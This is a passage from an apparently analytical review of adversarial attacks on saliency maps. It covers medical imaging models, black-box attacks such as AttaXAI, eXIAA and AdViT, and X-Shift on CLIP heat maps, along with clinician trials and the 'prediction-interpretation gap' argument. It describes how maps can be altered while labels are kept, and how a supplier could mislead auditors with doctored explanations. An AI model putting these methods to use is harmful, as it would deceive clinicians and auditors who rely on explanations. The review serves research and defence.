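Najafi and colleagues write that under attack the ordinary network's map shifts or becomes erratic, while the resistant networks' maps often stay on the anatomy, but they give no figures for this. Their observation agrees with the findings from the tissue slides, but the experiment as reported can't show whether maps and predictions separate.

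### Retinal scans and ECGs

Repetto and colleagues instead attacked only the map. The label had to stay the same, but the confidence could drift because the penalty on that drift had a weight of only 0.0001.

The retinal images are optical coherence tomography scans, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section, and the networks sort them into four diagnoses. For ResNet-50, the attack reduced the SSIM of gradient maps to 0.30 on these scans, 0.29 on skin lesions and 0.31 on children's chest X-rays, so it degraded the maps about equally on three very different kinds of image.

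DeepLIFT varied more, with an SSIM on the same network of 0.73 for the retina, 0.47 for skin and 0.39 for the chest. One possible reason is the dark background in retinal scans. If DeepLIFT's reference image is black, dark pixels get scores near zero both before and after the attack, so those areas match even when the rest of the map changes.

Repetto and colleagues argue that SSIM is too strict for doctors, who care about regions rather than single pixels. They propose blurring each map slightly, scaling it to sum to 1, and taking 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two maps. By this measure, the gradient maps for skin lesions scored 0.75, which they take as a sign that the overall structure survived.

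That reading needs a baseline, because any two maps that spread importance thinly will score as similar on this measure. Suppose one map gives four regions the scores 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2. The maps give their highest scores to different regions, yet the measure gives 0.97.

The evidence for electrocardiograms (ECGs) is much weaker. Jia, Zhu and Lv (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias*, write that background noise or a slight movement of an electrode can drastically shift a heat map over the trace without changing the prediction. This is plausible given the results with images, but they provide no data or reference for it.

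### Who would alter a medical image?

Every attack described so far was an experiment. In a hospital, an image passes from the scanner to an archive and then to the model, and anyone who can write to the files along the way could alter it. Someone who profits from a particular diagnosis, for instance by billing for the treatment, would want to change the prediction. They would need to preserve the map only if they expected somebody to check it.

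However, an attacker who can alter the pixels of an archived scan can probably also replace it with another patient's. An invisible change is worth the trouble only if someone will look at the image and would notice the swap. But someone who looks carefully may still make the right diagnosis, as the pathologist did. The attack is therefore most useful where people only glance at the image and leave the judgement to the model.

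Foote and colleagues made one version of the attack that would be easier to use in practice. They used the training images to compute a single pattern that works on many patches. Adding it to 376 test patches that the model had correctly labelled as tumour changed the label on 319 (84.8%). An intruder would need the model's weights only once, to compute the pattern, and could then have a scanner add it to every image. But the pattern wasn't designed to preserve the saliency map, and in their example the map changed.

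Repetto and colleagues suggest that an attack that changes the saliency map but not the diagnosis could deceive an auditor, by making a model appear to rely on clinically sensible features when it relies on irrelevant or biased ones. The model's supplier has the best opportunity to do this, because it has the weights and may choose the demonstration images. A supplier could also tamper with the model itself, so the auditor should probably choose the images and check the model too.

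Repetto and colleagues also worry about biopsies. A doctor who uses the map to decide where to take tissue could sample the wrong place if the map highlights the wrong region, even when the label "malignant" is correct.

None of this requires an attacker if ordinary image faults do the same damage. Foote and colleagues list several sources of small changes in pathology slides, among them compression, rescanning, different scanners and different staining. On convolutional networks, as the last section described, the faults that changed maps most usually damaged the predictions as well. Repetto and colleagues also tested vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and compare the patches with one another. They used two saliency generators made for such networks: AttnLRP, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, and LibraGrad. These are the SSIM scores for skin lesions on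 a standard transformer (ViT) and a medical one (MedViT):

| Network and saliency generator | Attack | Lower contrast | JPEG | Speckle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, AttnLRP | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| ViT, LibraGrad | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| MedViT, AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| MedViT, LibraGrad | 0.28 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The first row is odd because an optimised attack disturbed the map less than lowering the contrast did, and lower contrast barely affected accuracy (0.92, against 0.93 on clean images). The comparison isn't even, since the attack could change each pixel by only 2 levels out of 255 and ordinary faults can change pixels by much more. Still, the result suggests the attack was weak against AttnLRP, and a high score against a weak attack is poor evidence that a saliency generator is safe.

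JPEG compression and speckle again reduced accuracy, here to between 0.72 and 0.80, so lower contrast gives a cleaner comparison with the attack. On MedViT, lowering the contrast changed the saliency maps far less than the attack did.

### What clinicians do with a map

How much harm a false map can do depends on how clinicians use genuine ones. In *Evaluating the clinical utility of artificial intelligence assistance and its explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour, on 25 MRI scans each. The surgeons answered first without help, then with a model's prediction, and then with a SmoothGrad map as well.

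In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review of 51 studies, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) report that the surgeons averaged 82.5% accuracy unaided, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the map added. Over 25 scans, the surgeons each got an average of 1.3 more answers right with the prediction. Adding the map raised this by 0.2, or one more correct answer for every five surgeons, which wasn't statistically significant. The model's own accuracy was 88.0%, about the same as that of the surgeons who had both the prediction and the map.

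According to the review, 31% of the decision changes that the explanations prompted were wrong, so the small net gain combines changes for the better and for the worse. The order of the test may also have limited the map's effect, because each surgeon saw it only after seeing the prediction and answering once with its help.

Other careful trials that Ud Din and colleagues describe point the same way:

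- In an emergency department, 45 physicians saw predictions and Grad-CAM maps for chest X-rays during the COVID-19 pandemic. They didn't change their diagnoses.
- Sixteen orthopaedists were no more accurate with coloured saliency maps than with predictions alone.
- In a breast cancer study, 28 clinicians became less accurate as the system added maps and further detail to its predictions. Their trust in it stayed the same.

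The review's overall tally looks far more favourable, with 23 of the 34 studies that measured diagnostic decisions reporting a benefit, but a study can count as positive even if the explanation contributed almost nothing. The review cites the neurosurgeons as an example of a benefit because of the rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, nearly all of which came from the prediction. There are exceptions, such as a trial in three hospitals that found a significant improvement. Ud Din and colleagues rate 31 of the studies as having a high risk of bias, often because only a few clinicians took part.

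None of the trials that the review singles out showed clinicians a map that an attacker had altered. The closest experiment involved 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, and used heat maps that the researchers designed by hand. Ud Din and colleagues left it out of their main analysis for that reason, but hand-designed maps are more like an attacker's, because somebody chose what they would show. The heat maps did not reduce the radiologists' reliance on wrong suggestions, with or without numbers attached. In an eye-tracking study, physicians paid no more attention to the explanation when the AI's advice was unsafe.

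If clinicians don't use maps to catch wrong predictions, an attacker gains little by preserving the map, because most of the harm comes from the wrong label, which an ordinary attack would also produce. ADV² matters more for software that screens images by their maps, and for auditors who study maps closely. It could also matter in hospitals that rely on the map as a safeguard. Some may do so because explanations can increase trust, as 24 of the 33 studies in the review that measured trust found.

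These trials mostly measured whether the diagnosis was right. They provide much less evidence about tasks where the clinician needs a location, such as choosing where to take a biopsy. In those tasks, a false map could cause harm even when the model's diagnosis matches the clinician's.

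## Attacks with limited access, and attacks on vision-language models

Nearly all the attacks described so far use gradients, which an attacker can compute only with the model's weights. The main exception is the test on the commercial radiology prototype, which used images altered to fool substitute models. Many deployed models give users only a prediction and perhaps a map, so the threat depends partly on what an attacker can do with those outputs. It also depends on whether the attacks work on newer architectures, since most of the evidence comes from convolutional networks.

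### Copying a chosen map without gradients

*Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper, 2023) introduces *AttaXAI*, which, like the attack by Dombrowski and colleagues, makes one image produce another image's saliency map while the model's output stays the same. The two attacks use much the same loss, with one term for the distance to the target map and one for the change in the output, but AttaXAI needs only the model's output and the saliency map for each image it submits.

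AttaXAI estimates the gradient by trial and error, using a method called an *evolution strategy*. In each round, it makes λ noisy copies *z_k* of the current image *x̂*, submits them all, and computes the loss 𝓛 for each. It then combines the noise patterns, weighted by their losses:

$$\nabla J \approx \frac{1}{\lambda} \sum_{k=1}^{\lambda} \mathcal{L}(z_k) \, \frac{z_k - \hat{x}}{\sigma^2}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Noise patterns that raise the loss get more weight in the sum, so moving the image in the opposite direction tends to lower the loss.

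This method also overcomes the ReLU problem without softplus. In the max(*x₁*, *x₂*) example, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per pixel to copies of (1.00, 0.99) moves about 24% of them past the tie, where the map flips from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The difference between their losses and those of the other copies gives the search a direction.

Vitrack Tamam and colleagues attacked two networks on ImageNet (VGG16 and Inception-v3) and two on CIFAR-100, which contains tiny photographs in 100 classes (VGG16 and MobileNet). They generated saliency maps with gradient, gradient × input, guided backpropagation, LRP and DeepLIFT. For each configuration, they drew 100 random pairs of images and allowed 50,000 queries per attack. Every altered image kept its label, and in the examples the altered map closely resembles the target.

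The average results are harder to interpret. For VGG16 on ImageNet, the mean squared error between the altered map and its target was 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ at the end of the attack, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.000028. If each map sums to 1, as in the work of Dombrowski and colleagues, this is larger than the average score in a map, about 0.00002. The brightest regions could still match well, because saliency scores are very uneven. The table of results starts at 10,000 queries, so it doesn't show the error before the attack.

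The change to the image is also larger than one might expect. Vitrack Tamam and colleagues list closeness to the original image as a goal, but their loss has no term for it and their algorithm sets no perturbation budget. For VGG16 on ImageNet, the mean squared change in the pixels grew from 0.010 after 10,000 queries to 0.033 after 50,000, while the map error fell by only about a third. On a scale from 0 to 1, 0.033 corresponds to a typical change of 46 levels out of 255, which would be easy to see. If they measured it after the usual standardisation of ImageNet pixels, it is closer to 10 levels. (For Inception-v3, the last value in the table is 0.00000033, almost certainly a misprint for 0.033.)

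They conclude that gradient maps are the least robust and guided backpropagation the most. This holds for VGG16 and MobileNet, but on Inception-v3 both methods were among the easiest to manipulate.

An attacker would also need the map as an array of numbers, which a system that only displays a coloured picture may not provide. At one query per second, 50,000 queries would take almost 14 hours. Many runs stopped improving after about 25,000 queries, which would still take seven hours. The operator could also limit the number of requests.

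### Borrowing pixels from the runner-up class

Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, avoid the long search. They describe earlier attacks on maps as requiring access to the model, although AttaXAI had already done without it. Their own attack, *eXIAA*, changes the image in one step:

1. It finds the class with the second-highest probability for the original image. If the model predicts "dog", this might be "cat".
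2. From a collection of cat images, it picks one that the model labels "cat" with very high confidence.
3. It computes the saliency map of the cat image and selects a share *k* of the positive scores, starting with the highest.
4. It blends the cat image's values at those positions into the dog image.

The new value at each selected position is (1 − α) times the original value plus α times the borrowed one, so the blend can change a value by at most α times the full range. This limit is just under 8 levels out of 255 at α = 0.03, about the same as the budget in many white-box attacks, and 38 levels at α = 0.15. Pesce and colleagues chose the range of α so that the changes run from unnoticeable to "quite visible", and they plot the SSIM between the original and altered images.

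They tested a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, ViT-B16, on ImageNet, with gradient maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP, which averages DeepLIFT scores over several reference images. They measured the map change as the sum of the absolute differences divided by the sum of the original scores, so two positive maps with equal totals and no overlap would differ by 200%. For comparison, they added random noise to the same images. These are some of the DeepLIFT SHAP results, with eXIAA first and noise second:

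| Network | α | Share *k* | Change in map | Change in confidence, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.03 | 1% | 11.5% / 15.1% | 0.33 / 0.14 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.03 | 10% | 37.6% / 35.4% | 1.06 / 0.43 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.15 | 80% | 110.6% / 96.4% | 16.76 / 6.92 |
| ViT-B16 | 0.03 | 1% | 25.9% / 11.0% | 0.34 / 0.06 |
| ViT-B16 | 0.03 | 10% | 71.9% / 31.5% | 1.08 / 0.18 |
| ViT-B16 | 0.15 | 80% | 188.8% / 122.0% | 12.97 / 2.74 |

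On ResNet-18, eXIAA barely beats noise at a share of 10%. It does worse than noise at 1%, and at 5% for every value of α. On the transformer at the milder settings, it changes the map about twice as much as noise does.

But eXIAA also changes the confidence several times as much as noise does at the same setting. Comparing settings that change the confidence equally is a fairer test of whether it separates the map from the prediction. On ViT-B16, eXIAA with α = 0.03 and a share of 10% changed the map by 71.9% and the confidence by 1.08 points. Noise with α = 0.09 and a share of 20% changed the confidence by the same amount and the map by 85.6%. In a similar comparison on ResNet-18, eXIAA changed the map by 37.6% and noise changed it by 50.4%. So the borrowed pixels have a larger effect than noise at a given α, but they don't separate the map from the prediction any better.

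The method also doesn't check whether the label has changed, and Pesce and colleagues report average changes in confidence but not how many labels changed. When average confidence changes by 1 point, few labels are likely to flip, but at 17 points some probably do. The attacker also can't choose which regions the saliency map marks as important. Attacking models that give a separate probability for each finding, such as those for chest radiographs, would require modifying the method, which Pesce and colleagues leave for future work.

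### Preserving the map takes far fewer queries

The search is easier for attackers who want a wrong label and an unchanged saliency map. In *Breaking the Illusion of Security via Interpretation*, Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues (2025) built *AdViT*, an attack of this kind on vision transformers. They tested it on nine transformers, using 1,000 ImageNet images that the target model had classified correctly with more than 70% confidence.

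They used two saliency generators. *Transformer Interpreter* combines gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation with the network's attention weights, which record how strongly each patch draws on the others. *IA-RED²* adds small trained modules that score how informative each patch is and drop the uninformative ones.

With white-box access, AdViT changed every label, and the maps kept an IoU above 0.8 with the originals. Its loss resembles that of ADV², but also applies the network's final classification layer to the output of every earlier block, so the attack pushes all the blocks towards a wrong label.

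An attacker without access to the target model's weights starts with a substitute transformer. Submitting images altered for one model to another, with no further modification, changed between 15% and 86% of the labels. This worked best between closely related models, such as ViT-L and ViT-B. Zhang and colleagues had left open whether map-preserving attacks carry over to other models. AdViT suggests that they do, though not reliably between models of different designs.

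A *genetic algorithm* raised the attack's success rate against ViT-B and ViT-L to between 82% and 100%, using an average of 120 to 197 queries. It starts with five altered images from the substitute model, picks two at random, and submits them to the real model. It then mixes their pixels, taking most from the more successful image, makes a few random changes, and repeats until the real model gives the wrong label.

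The algorithm never queries the real model's map. It relies on map-preserving changes from the substitute, which seems to work, because the IoU stayed at about 0.80. The Square attack, which ignores the map, left an IoU of only about 0.40, so the stability of transformers' maps doesn't fully explain the high score.

AdViT needed less than a hundredth as many queries as AttaXAI. The substitute explains part of the difference, but the attacks also have different goals. AdViT only has to make the model choose any wrong class, while AttaXAI has to match tens of thousands of map values.

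Abdukhamidov and colleagues also attacked four models that anyone can query online, released by Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and DeepMind. The genetic algorithm changed 73% to 100% of the labels, with about 200 queries on average, but the wrong labels had average probabilities of only 0.22 to 0.30. The results for these four models include no map scores, so they don't show whether the attack preserved the saliency maps.

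Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Interpretable Deep Learning Systems*, had already criticised earlier attacks for assuming white-box access and presented their own as a first attempt to do without it. Most of the AdViT team had also built an earlier attack with a genetic algorithm, described in *Microbial Genetic Algorithm-based Black-box Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2023). They report success rates of 95% to 100% on ImageNet and CIFAR images. An average of 69% of the altered images still worked when used against other models.

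Attacks aimed only at the prediction can leave some transformer saliency maps largely unchanged. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022), the maps for the transformer DeiT-S after three such attacks had average correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 with the originals. The maps came from *attention rollout*, which combines the attention weights of all layers without reference to any class. Changing the predicted label therefore doesn't switch the map from "dog" to "cat", so an attacker has much less to correct. The attacks also changed the images very little, by roughly one level out of 255.

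### How CLIP makes its heat maps

A *vision-language model* handles images and text together. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder that each turn their input into a vector. Training on batches of captioned images adjusts both encoders so that each image's vector points in nearly the same direction as its own caption's vector and away from those of the other captions in the batch.

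To classify an image, a user writes a short text for each possible label, such as "a photo of a bench". If *v(x)* is the image's vector and *t_c* the vector for label *c*, both scaled to length 1, the probability is

$$P_c(x) = \frac{\exp(v(x) \cdot t_c / \tau)}{\sum_k \exp(v(x) \cdot t_k / \tau)}$$

The number τ, called the temperature, controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the probabilities.

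When the image encoder is a vision transformer, it also produces a vector *v_p(x)* for each patch *p*. A simple heat map compares each of these with the text:

$$M_c(p) = v_p(x) \cdot t_c$$

The patches that best match "bench" appear bright. The prediction, however, comes from *v(x)*, which the encoder computes from an additional vector that combines information from all the patches. The final patch vectors depend on the same earlier layers as this vector but aren't used to compute the probability, and the training compares only whole images with captions. An attacker may therefore be able to change the patch vectors without changing the prediction much.

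### Redirecting a CLIP heat map

Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, a paper for a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, attack these patch vectors. In one example, CLIP labels a photograph "bench", and the attack tries to move the heat map towards "ground" while keeping the label. The attack is called *X-Shift*, and its main loss term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{xai} = -\frac{1}{K} \sum_{p \in \text{top } K} v_p \cdot t_{target} + \frac{\alpha}{N-K} \sum_{p \notin \text{top } K} v_p \cdot t_{target}$$

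where *N* is the number of patches. Lowering this loss makes the *K* patches that best match the target text match it even better and makes the others match it less. A second term keeps the original label, a third makes each patch match the target text better than any other label, and a fourth is meant to sharpen the map. (As printed, the fourth would flatten the map, since it is smallest when all patches score equally.) After each step, the attack keeps only the largest pixel changes and undoes the rest.

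Babadi and Karimipour call this grey-box access and write that the attack needs no access to the model's parameters. But it needs gradients with respect to the image, which an attacker normally gets by running a copy of the model. This is usually called white-box access, and it is easy to obtain here because CLIP's weights are public.

They tested three CLIP encoders on ImageNet and two collections of captioned photographs, Flickr30k and MS-COCO. The IoU between the brightest patches before and after the attack ranged from 0.45 to 0.55 on ImageNet, from 0.56 to 0.61 on MS-COCO, and from 0.73 to 0.87 on Flickr30k. An IoU of 0.45 means that 62% of the brightest patches stayed the same, and 0.87 means 93%. These figures don't support the claim that the maps "can be arbitrarily manipulated". Without a random-noise control, it is also hard to tell how much of the change the search caused.

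They also leave unclear which map they measured. They define the IoU on the map for the "target concept", and elsewhere they use "target" to mean the attacker's text. If it means the same here, the scores compare the "ground" map before and after the attack, but a user would normally look at the map for the predicted label, "bench".

The evidence that the predictions stayed the same is weaker than it looks. No probability changed by more than 0.004 on average, but in the paper's own comparison, ordinary attacks that did change the label moved the probabilities by only 0.0014 to 0.0061. The changes are probably this small because the calculation left out the temperature (τ), as the printed loss for keeping the label does. Suppose 80 labels have about equal similarities, so each has a probability of about 0.0125. Without the temperature, raising one similarity by 0.1 would make that label the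 winner but increase its probability by only about 0.0013. With τ = 0.01, the same change would multiply the label's odds by about 22,000.

A count of unchanged labels would settle this, but Babadi and Karimipour report the label directly for only two examples, an airplane and a cat, and X-Shift changed neither. For two of the encoders on ImageNet, the cosine similarity between the whole-image vectors before and after the attack fell to about 0.81 (identical directions would give 1). ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them similar, so a shift of that size might well change some labels.

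Those two examples also compare X-Shift with ordinary attacks, which changed the labels and moved the maps further than X-Shift did. But the ordinary attacks had a budget of 128 out of 255, while X-Shift had only 4. Running the ordinary attacks with a budget of 4 would have shown what the map term adds.

A test of the separate loss terms should help with this, but its table contradicts the paper's text. The text says the version without the map term barely moved the map, but in the table that version has the lowest IoU (0.72, against 0.79 for the full attack), which means it moved the map the most. Swapping two rows would fix most of the conflict, but then the version with only the map term would have the lowest similarity to the target text, even though that term increases this similarity.

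Images altered for one encoder had some effect on the others. IoUs were between 0.59 and 0.86 on those encoders, compared with 0.44 to 0.58 on the encoder the images were made for. This comparison has no noise control either.

Babadi and Karimipour motivate the attack with a model that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays, but they tested only everyday photographs. Repetto and colleagues showed on skin-lesion images that attacks can disturb the maps of a medical vision transformer, but that model has no text encoder, so its maps don't come from matching patches with words.

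### Comparing the attacks, and what other teams have repeated

The table gives the black-box results for AdViT and the α = 0.03, 10% setting for eXIAA.

| Attack | Access | Search | Models and images | Map | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttaXAI | Outputs and maps | Evolution strategy, 50,000 queries | Convolutional networks; ImageNet, CIFAR-100 | Moves towards another image's map | Every label kept |
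| eXIAA | Outputs, and the map of a borrowed image | One blending step | ResNet-18, ViT-B16; ImageNet | Changes by 38% and 72% | Confidence moves by about 1 point |
| AdViT | Outputs, and a substitute model | Genetic algorithm, 120 to 197 queries | ViT-B, ViT-L; ImageNet | IoU about 0.80 | Wrong label for 82% to 100% |
| X-Shift | Gradients | Gradient steps (400 in one test) | Three CLIP encoders; ImageNet, Flickr30k, MS-COCO | IoU 0.45 to 0.87 | Label kept in both examples reported |

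Two teams, using different methods, have now changed saliency maps without access to the model's weights, although eXIAA's advantage over noise is doubtful. Neither the eXIAA paper nor the X-Shift paper reruns AttaXAI, whose code is public. AdViT and the 2023 attack by Abdukhamidov and colleagues both preserve the map without access to the weights, but they share four authors, so they support each other less than two independent projects would.

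In the AdViT paper, Abdukhamidov and colleagues reran another team's attack, ADV², on their nine transformers. With Transformer Interpreter, ADV² gave the wrong labels average probabilities of 0.55 to 0.63, and its maps resembled the originals much less than AdViT's did. AdViT used 20 rounds, while ADV² originally ran for 800 or more. If the rerun gave both attacks 20 rounds, ADV² may have done badly only because it stopped too early.

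## The misalignment explanation: does the saliency generator describe a different thing from the predictor?

Attackers have separated saliency maps from predictions in convolutional networks, vision transformers and, less clearly, CLIP. In the ADV² paper, Zhang and colleagues suggest a cause that would explain most of these cases, the *prediction-interpretation gap*. They think a saliency generator describes only part of what the predictor does, so an attacker can change the rest. They call the gap "one root cause" in their abstract and, more cautiously, "one possible cause" in their conclusion.

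Their argument has three steps:

1. An attacker can choose the label and the map independently of each other.
2. The map therefore can't reflect everything that determines the label, so the saliency generator describes only part of the predictor's behaviour.
3. Each saliency generator describes a different part. To fool one of them, an attacker only has to make the altered image resemble the original in the one respect that this generator measures.

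As they see it, a gradient map uses only the gradient. CAM uses the activations deep inside the network and ignores how the pixels lead to the prediction, while MASK relates pixels to the prediction and ignores the activations. RTS relies on its own encoder and on patterns in its training data, either of which may differ from what the predictor does.

### Random labels with random maps

To test the first step, Zhang and colleagues gave ADV² a wrong class picked at random and a target map containing a rectangle or circle at a random position. The map had a score of 1 inside the shape and 0 outside. On ResNet-50, ADV² produced the chosen class for 99% of the images with MASK and for all of them with the other three saliency generators. The average probability of that class was at least 0.95.

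Those success rates cover only the labels. The results for the maps are average L1 distances from the attacked map to the target and to the original. The average distance from the original to the target isn't reported, but by the triangle inequality it must be at least the difference between the other two.

| Saliency generator | Attacked map to target | Attacked map to original | Original map to target |
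|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.10 | 0.16 | at least 0.06 |
| CAM | 0.04 | 0.50 | at least 0.46 |
| MASK | 0.15 | 0.42 | at least 0.27 |
| RTS | 0.07 | 0.49 | at least 0.42 |

The CAM maps started at least 0.46 from their targets and ended 0.04 away, so the attack worked. It also worked for RTS and, less precisely, for MASK.

The figures for gradient maps are inconclusive. The original maps may have been only 0.06 from their targets, closer than the attacked maps came. Gradient maps are mostly dark, so they are never far from a target that is also mostly dark. If the target shape covers 10% of the picture, a completely black map is 0.10 from the target. Zhang and colleagues judge that the sample gradient maps look like their targets, but the averages aren't enough to confirm this. The corner-square test on chest radiographs is better evidence that an attacker can draw a solid shape in a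 gradient map, though the prediction stayed the same in that test.

In a second experiment, the target was the map of an unaltered photograph from another class. For example, the attack might have to give a picture of a dog the label "fire engine" and the map of a photograph of a teapot. ADV² produced the wrong label every time for all four saliency generators, with an average probability of at least 0.99, and the maps closely resembled their targets. Dombrowski and colleagues had already given one photograph the map of another, but they held the network's output fixed.

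So an attacker can choose the label and the map separately, at least for CAM, MASK and RTS. This doesn't show that the generator describes only part of the predictor, because a map marks where the evidence for a label is, and the location and the label can vary independently even when both are correct. For example, unaltered photographs can show a dog or a cat on the left or the right. A perfect saliency generator would give a different map for each position, so someone free to choose the photograph could get any combination of label and map.

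The ADV² images are unusual because the change is too small to notice. In ordinary adversarial examples, a change of that size can alter the label, so it may also be able to alter which pixels the network relies on, in which case the new map would be correct.

MASK's map of the altered image may still describe the predictor correctly, because MASK tests regions directly by replacing them with noise. If a full run of MASK on that image marks the random circle, then noise in the circle does lower the probability of the wrong class. The attack would then have made the predictor depend on the circle.

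### Attacks made for one saliency generator and tested on another

Zhang and colleagues support the third step with a transfer test. They took images altered to preserve the map of one saliency generator and measured how well the others' maps survived. If all four generators described the same thing, preserving one map should preserve the rest. These are the L1 distances from the clean maps on ResNet-50, with an ordinary attack that ignores the maps in the last column:

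| Map compared | Attack made for gradient | Attack made for CAM | Attack made for MASK | Attack made for RTS | Ordinary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| CAM | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| RTS | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

They conclude that transfer is low, with maps about as different from the originals as after an ordinary attack. This is broadly right, but the results vary. Of the twelve transfers, six preserved the map better than the ordinary attack did, five did worse and one was the same. MASK maps were better preserved under an attack on any of the other three methods than under the ordinary attack, and RTS maps changed about 40% less under the attack on CAM than under the ordinary one. The 0.74 is strange and may be a misprint. RTS maps are almost entirely black and white,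 so it would mean that about three quarters of the pixels switched from one to the other.

The rerun by Abdukhamidov and colleagues supports low transfer for CAM but not for RTS.

The chest radiograph study also tested transfer, but between more closely related saliency generators. Its preprint reports how radiographs altered for integrated gradients affected six other kinds of map. The next table gives averages over the five findings for the map-preserving attack, with ResNet-152 first and DenseNet-121 second. The figures for direct attacks also come from the preprint and differ slightly from those in the journal version.

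| Saliency generator | SSIM with original, attacked directly | SSIM with original, attack made for integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.77 / 0.77 | 0.76 / 0.74 |
| Gradient × input | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.76 / 0.75 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.74 / 0.80 |
| XRAI | 0.85 / 0.78 | 0.76 / 0.82 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.85 / 0.78 | 0.86 / 0.85 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.86 / 0.81 | 0.76 / 0.60 |

An attack made for integrated gradients preserved plain gradient maps almost as well as an attack made for them, but it did noticeably worse for Grad-CAM. On DenseNet-121, it preserved XRAI and Guided Grad-CAM maps better than the attacks made for them did, which suggests that some of the similarity does not come from targeting a particular saliency method. The preprint has no ordinary attack for comparison, so these maps may be hard to change.

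The map-changing version avoids that doubt, because an unchanged map wouldn't come to resemble a square in the corner. After an attack on integrated gradients, the gradient maps had an SSIM of 0.89 and 0.90 with the square, about the same as after a direct attack. Grad-CAM maps reached 0.60 on ResNet-152 but only 0.28 on DenseNet-121. SmoothGrad maps reached only 0.27 and 0.34, even though SmoothGrad averages gradients, so not every gradient method follows the pattern.

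These map-changing figures need caution because the preprint's separate tables for the five findings contain exactly the same numbers, so they give at most one result. Every table lists an AUC of 0.88, which is the average over the findings, although the separate AUCs ranged from about 0.83 to 0.93. Perhaps someone copied a table of averages five times.

The two studies suggest that attacks carry over between saliency generators that perform similar calculations. This fits the claim that each kind of generator measures something different. But it is evidence about how the generators relate to one another, and we can infer little from it about how any of them relates to the predictor. Transfer from CAM to the other three would be low if CAM described the predictor perfectly and the others were wrong, but it would also be low if all four correctly measured different things.

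### What completeness guarantees

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on the gap. With integrated gradients, the change in the prediction can't exceed the total change in the map (Proposition 1). They use this to explain why gradient maps were the hardest to preserve.

They consider a predictor with two classes, where *F(x)* is the probability of the positive class, and an attacker who raises it by adding δ to the image. Following the straight line from *x* to *x + δ* and adding up the slopes gives

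$$F(x+\delta) - F(x) = \sum_i \delta_i v_i, \qquad v_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x + t\delta)}{\partial x_i} \, dt$$

A sum can't exceed the sum of its terms' absolute values, so

$$F(x+\delta) - F(x) \le \sum_i |\delta_i v_i|$$

The terms δ_i v_i are the integrated gradients of the altered image when the original image serves as the baseline. Zhang and colleagues use the right-hand side as a proxy for the change in the map. But the original's map is blank when the original is its own baseline, because the path has no length. The proof therefore compares two maps that users would not normally see.

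Completeness gives the same result for the maps that users do see. Let *b* be any fixed baseline, such as a black image, and *m(x)* the map computed from it. The scores then add up to *F(x) − F(b)*. Writing this for both images and subtracting cancels *F(b)*:

$$F(x+\delta) - F(x) = \sum_i \left( m_i(x+\delta) - m_i(x) \right) \le \| m(x+\delta) - m(x) \|_1$$

This version uses only the completeness property of integrated gradients, so it also applies to raw CAM maps, with the logit in place of the probability.

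*Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* applies the same step once for each class to get the two-class limit already described for CAM. The paper extends this limit to maps whose scores sum to any increasing function of the logit.

It also measures how close real attacks come to the minimum change in the maps that completeness requires. On a small network trained on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), the median change was 9.82 and the median required change was 8.11. On CIFAR-10, the medians were 4.36 and 3.54. In both cases, the attacks changed the maps only about a fifth more than required.

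This may give little protection in practice. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 scores, and even if the probability rises from 0 to 1, the scores only have to change by a total of 1, an average of less than 0.00001 each. The scores may also be tiny, so the change should be measured relative to the map. In the linear example, the relative change was only 2%, because the positive and negative scores largely cancel.

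A large relative change can also be invisible on the screen. Suppose a map has two scores, 0.006 and 0.004, and an attack raises them to 0.6 and 0.4. The prediction and the sum of the scores both rise by 0.99, as completeness requires. But software that divides each map by its highest score displays 1 and 0.67 both times, so the user sees no difference.

The inequality has other limits too:

- It applies only if both maps explain the same output. The main ADV² experiments compared the maps of two different classes, so the proposition doesn't cover them.
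- It limits only map-preserving attacks. When the prediction stays the same, the left-hand side is zero and the map can change by any amount, as in the example of the larger of two pixels.
- It fails for plain gradient maps, which don't satisfy completeness, as the linear example showed. Zhang and colleagues extend their result to other gradient methods because they regard these methods as fundamentally equivalent, but on this point they differ.

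Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't rule out effective attacks. The map may have to change much more than the proposition requires before anyone notices, and an attacker could use a method that depends less on gradients.

Completeness makes the idea of a partial description more precise. It ties the map to the prediction through a single equation for the map's total. Only other features of the network restrict the remaining 150,527 degrees of freedom.

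### Is the argument circular?

One objection is that the gap between the saliency generator and the predictor explains nothing, because the argument is circular. The evidence for the gap is that attackers can change the map and the prediction separately, which is also what Zhang and colleagues use the gap to explain.

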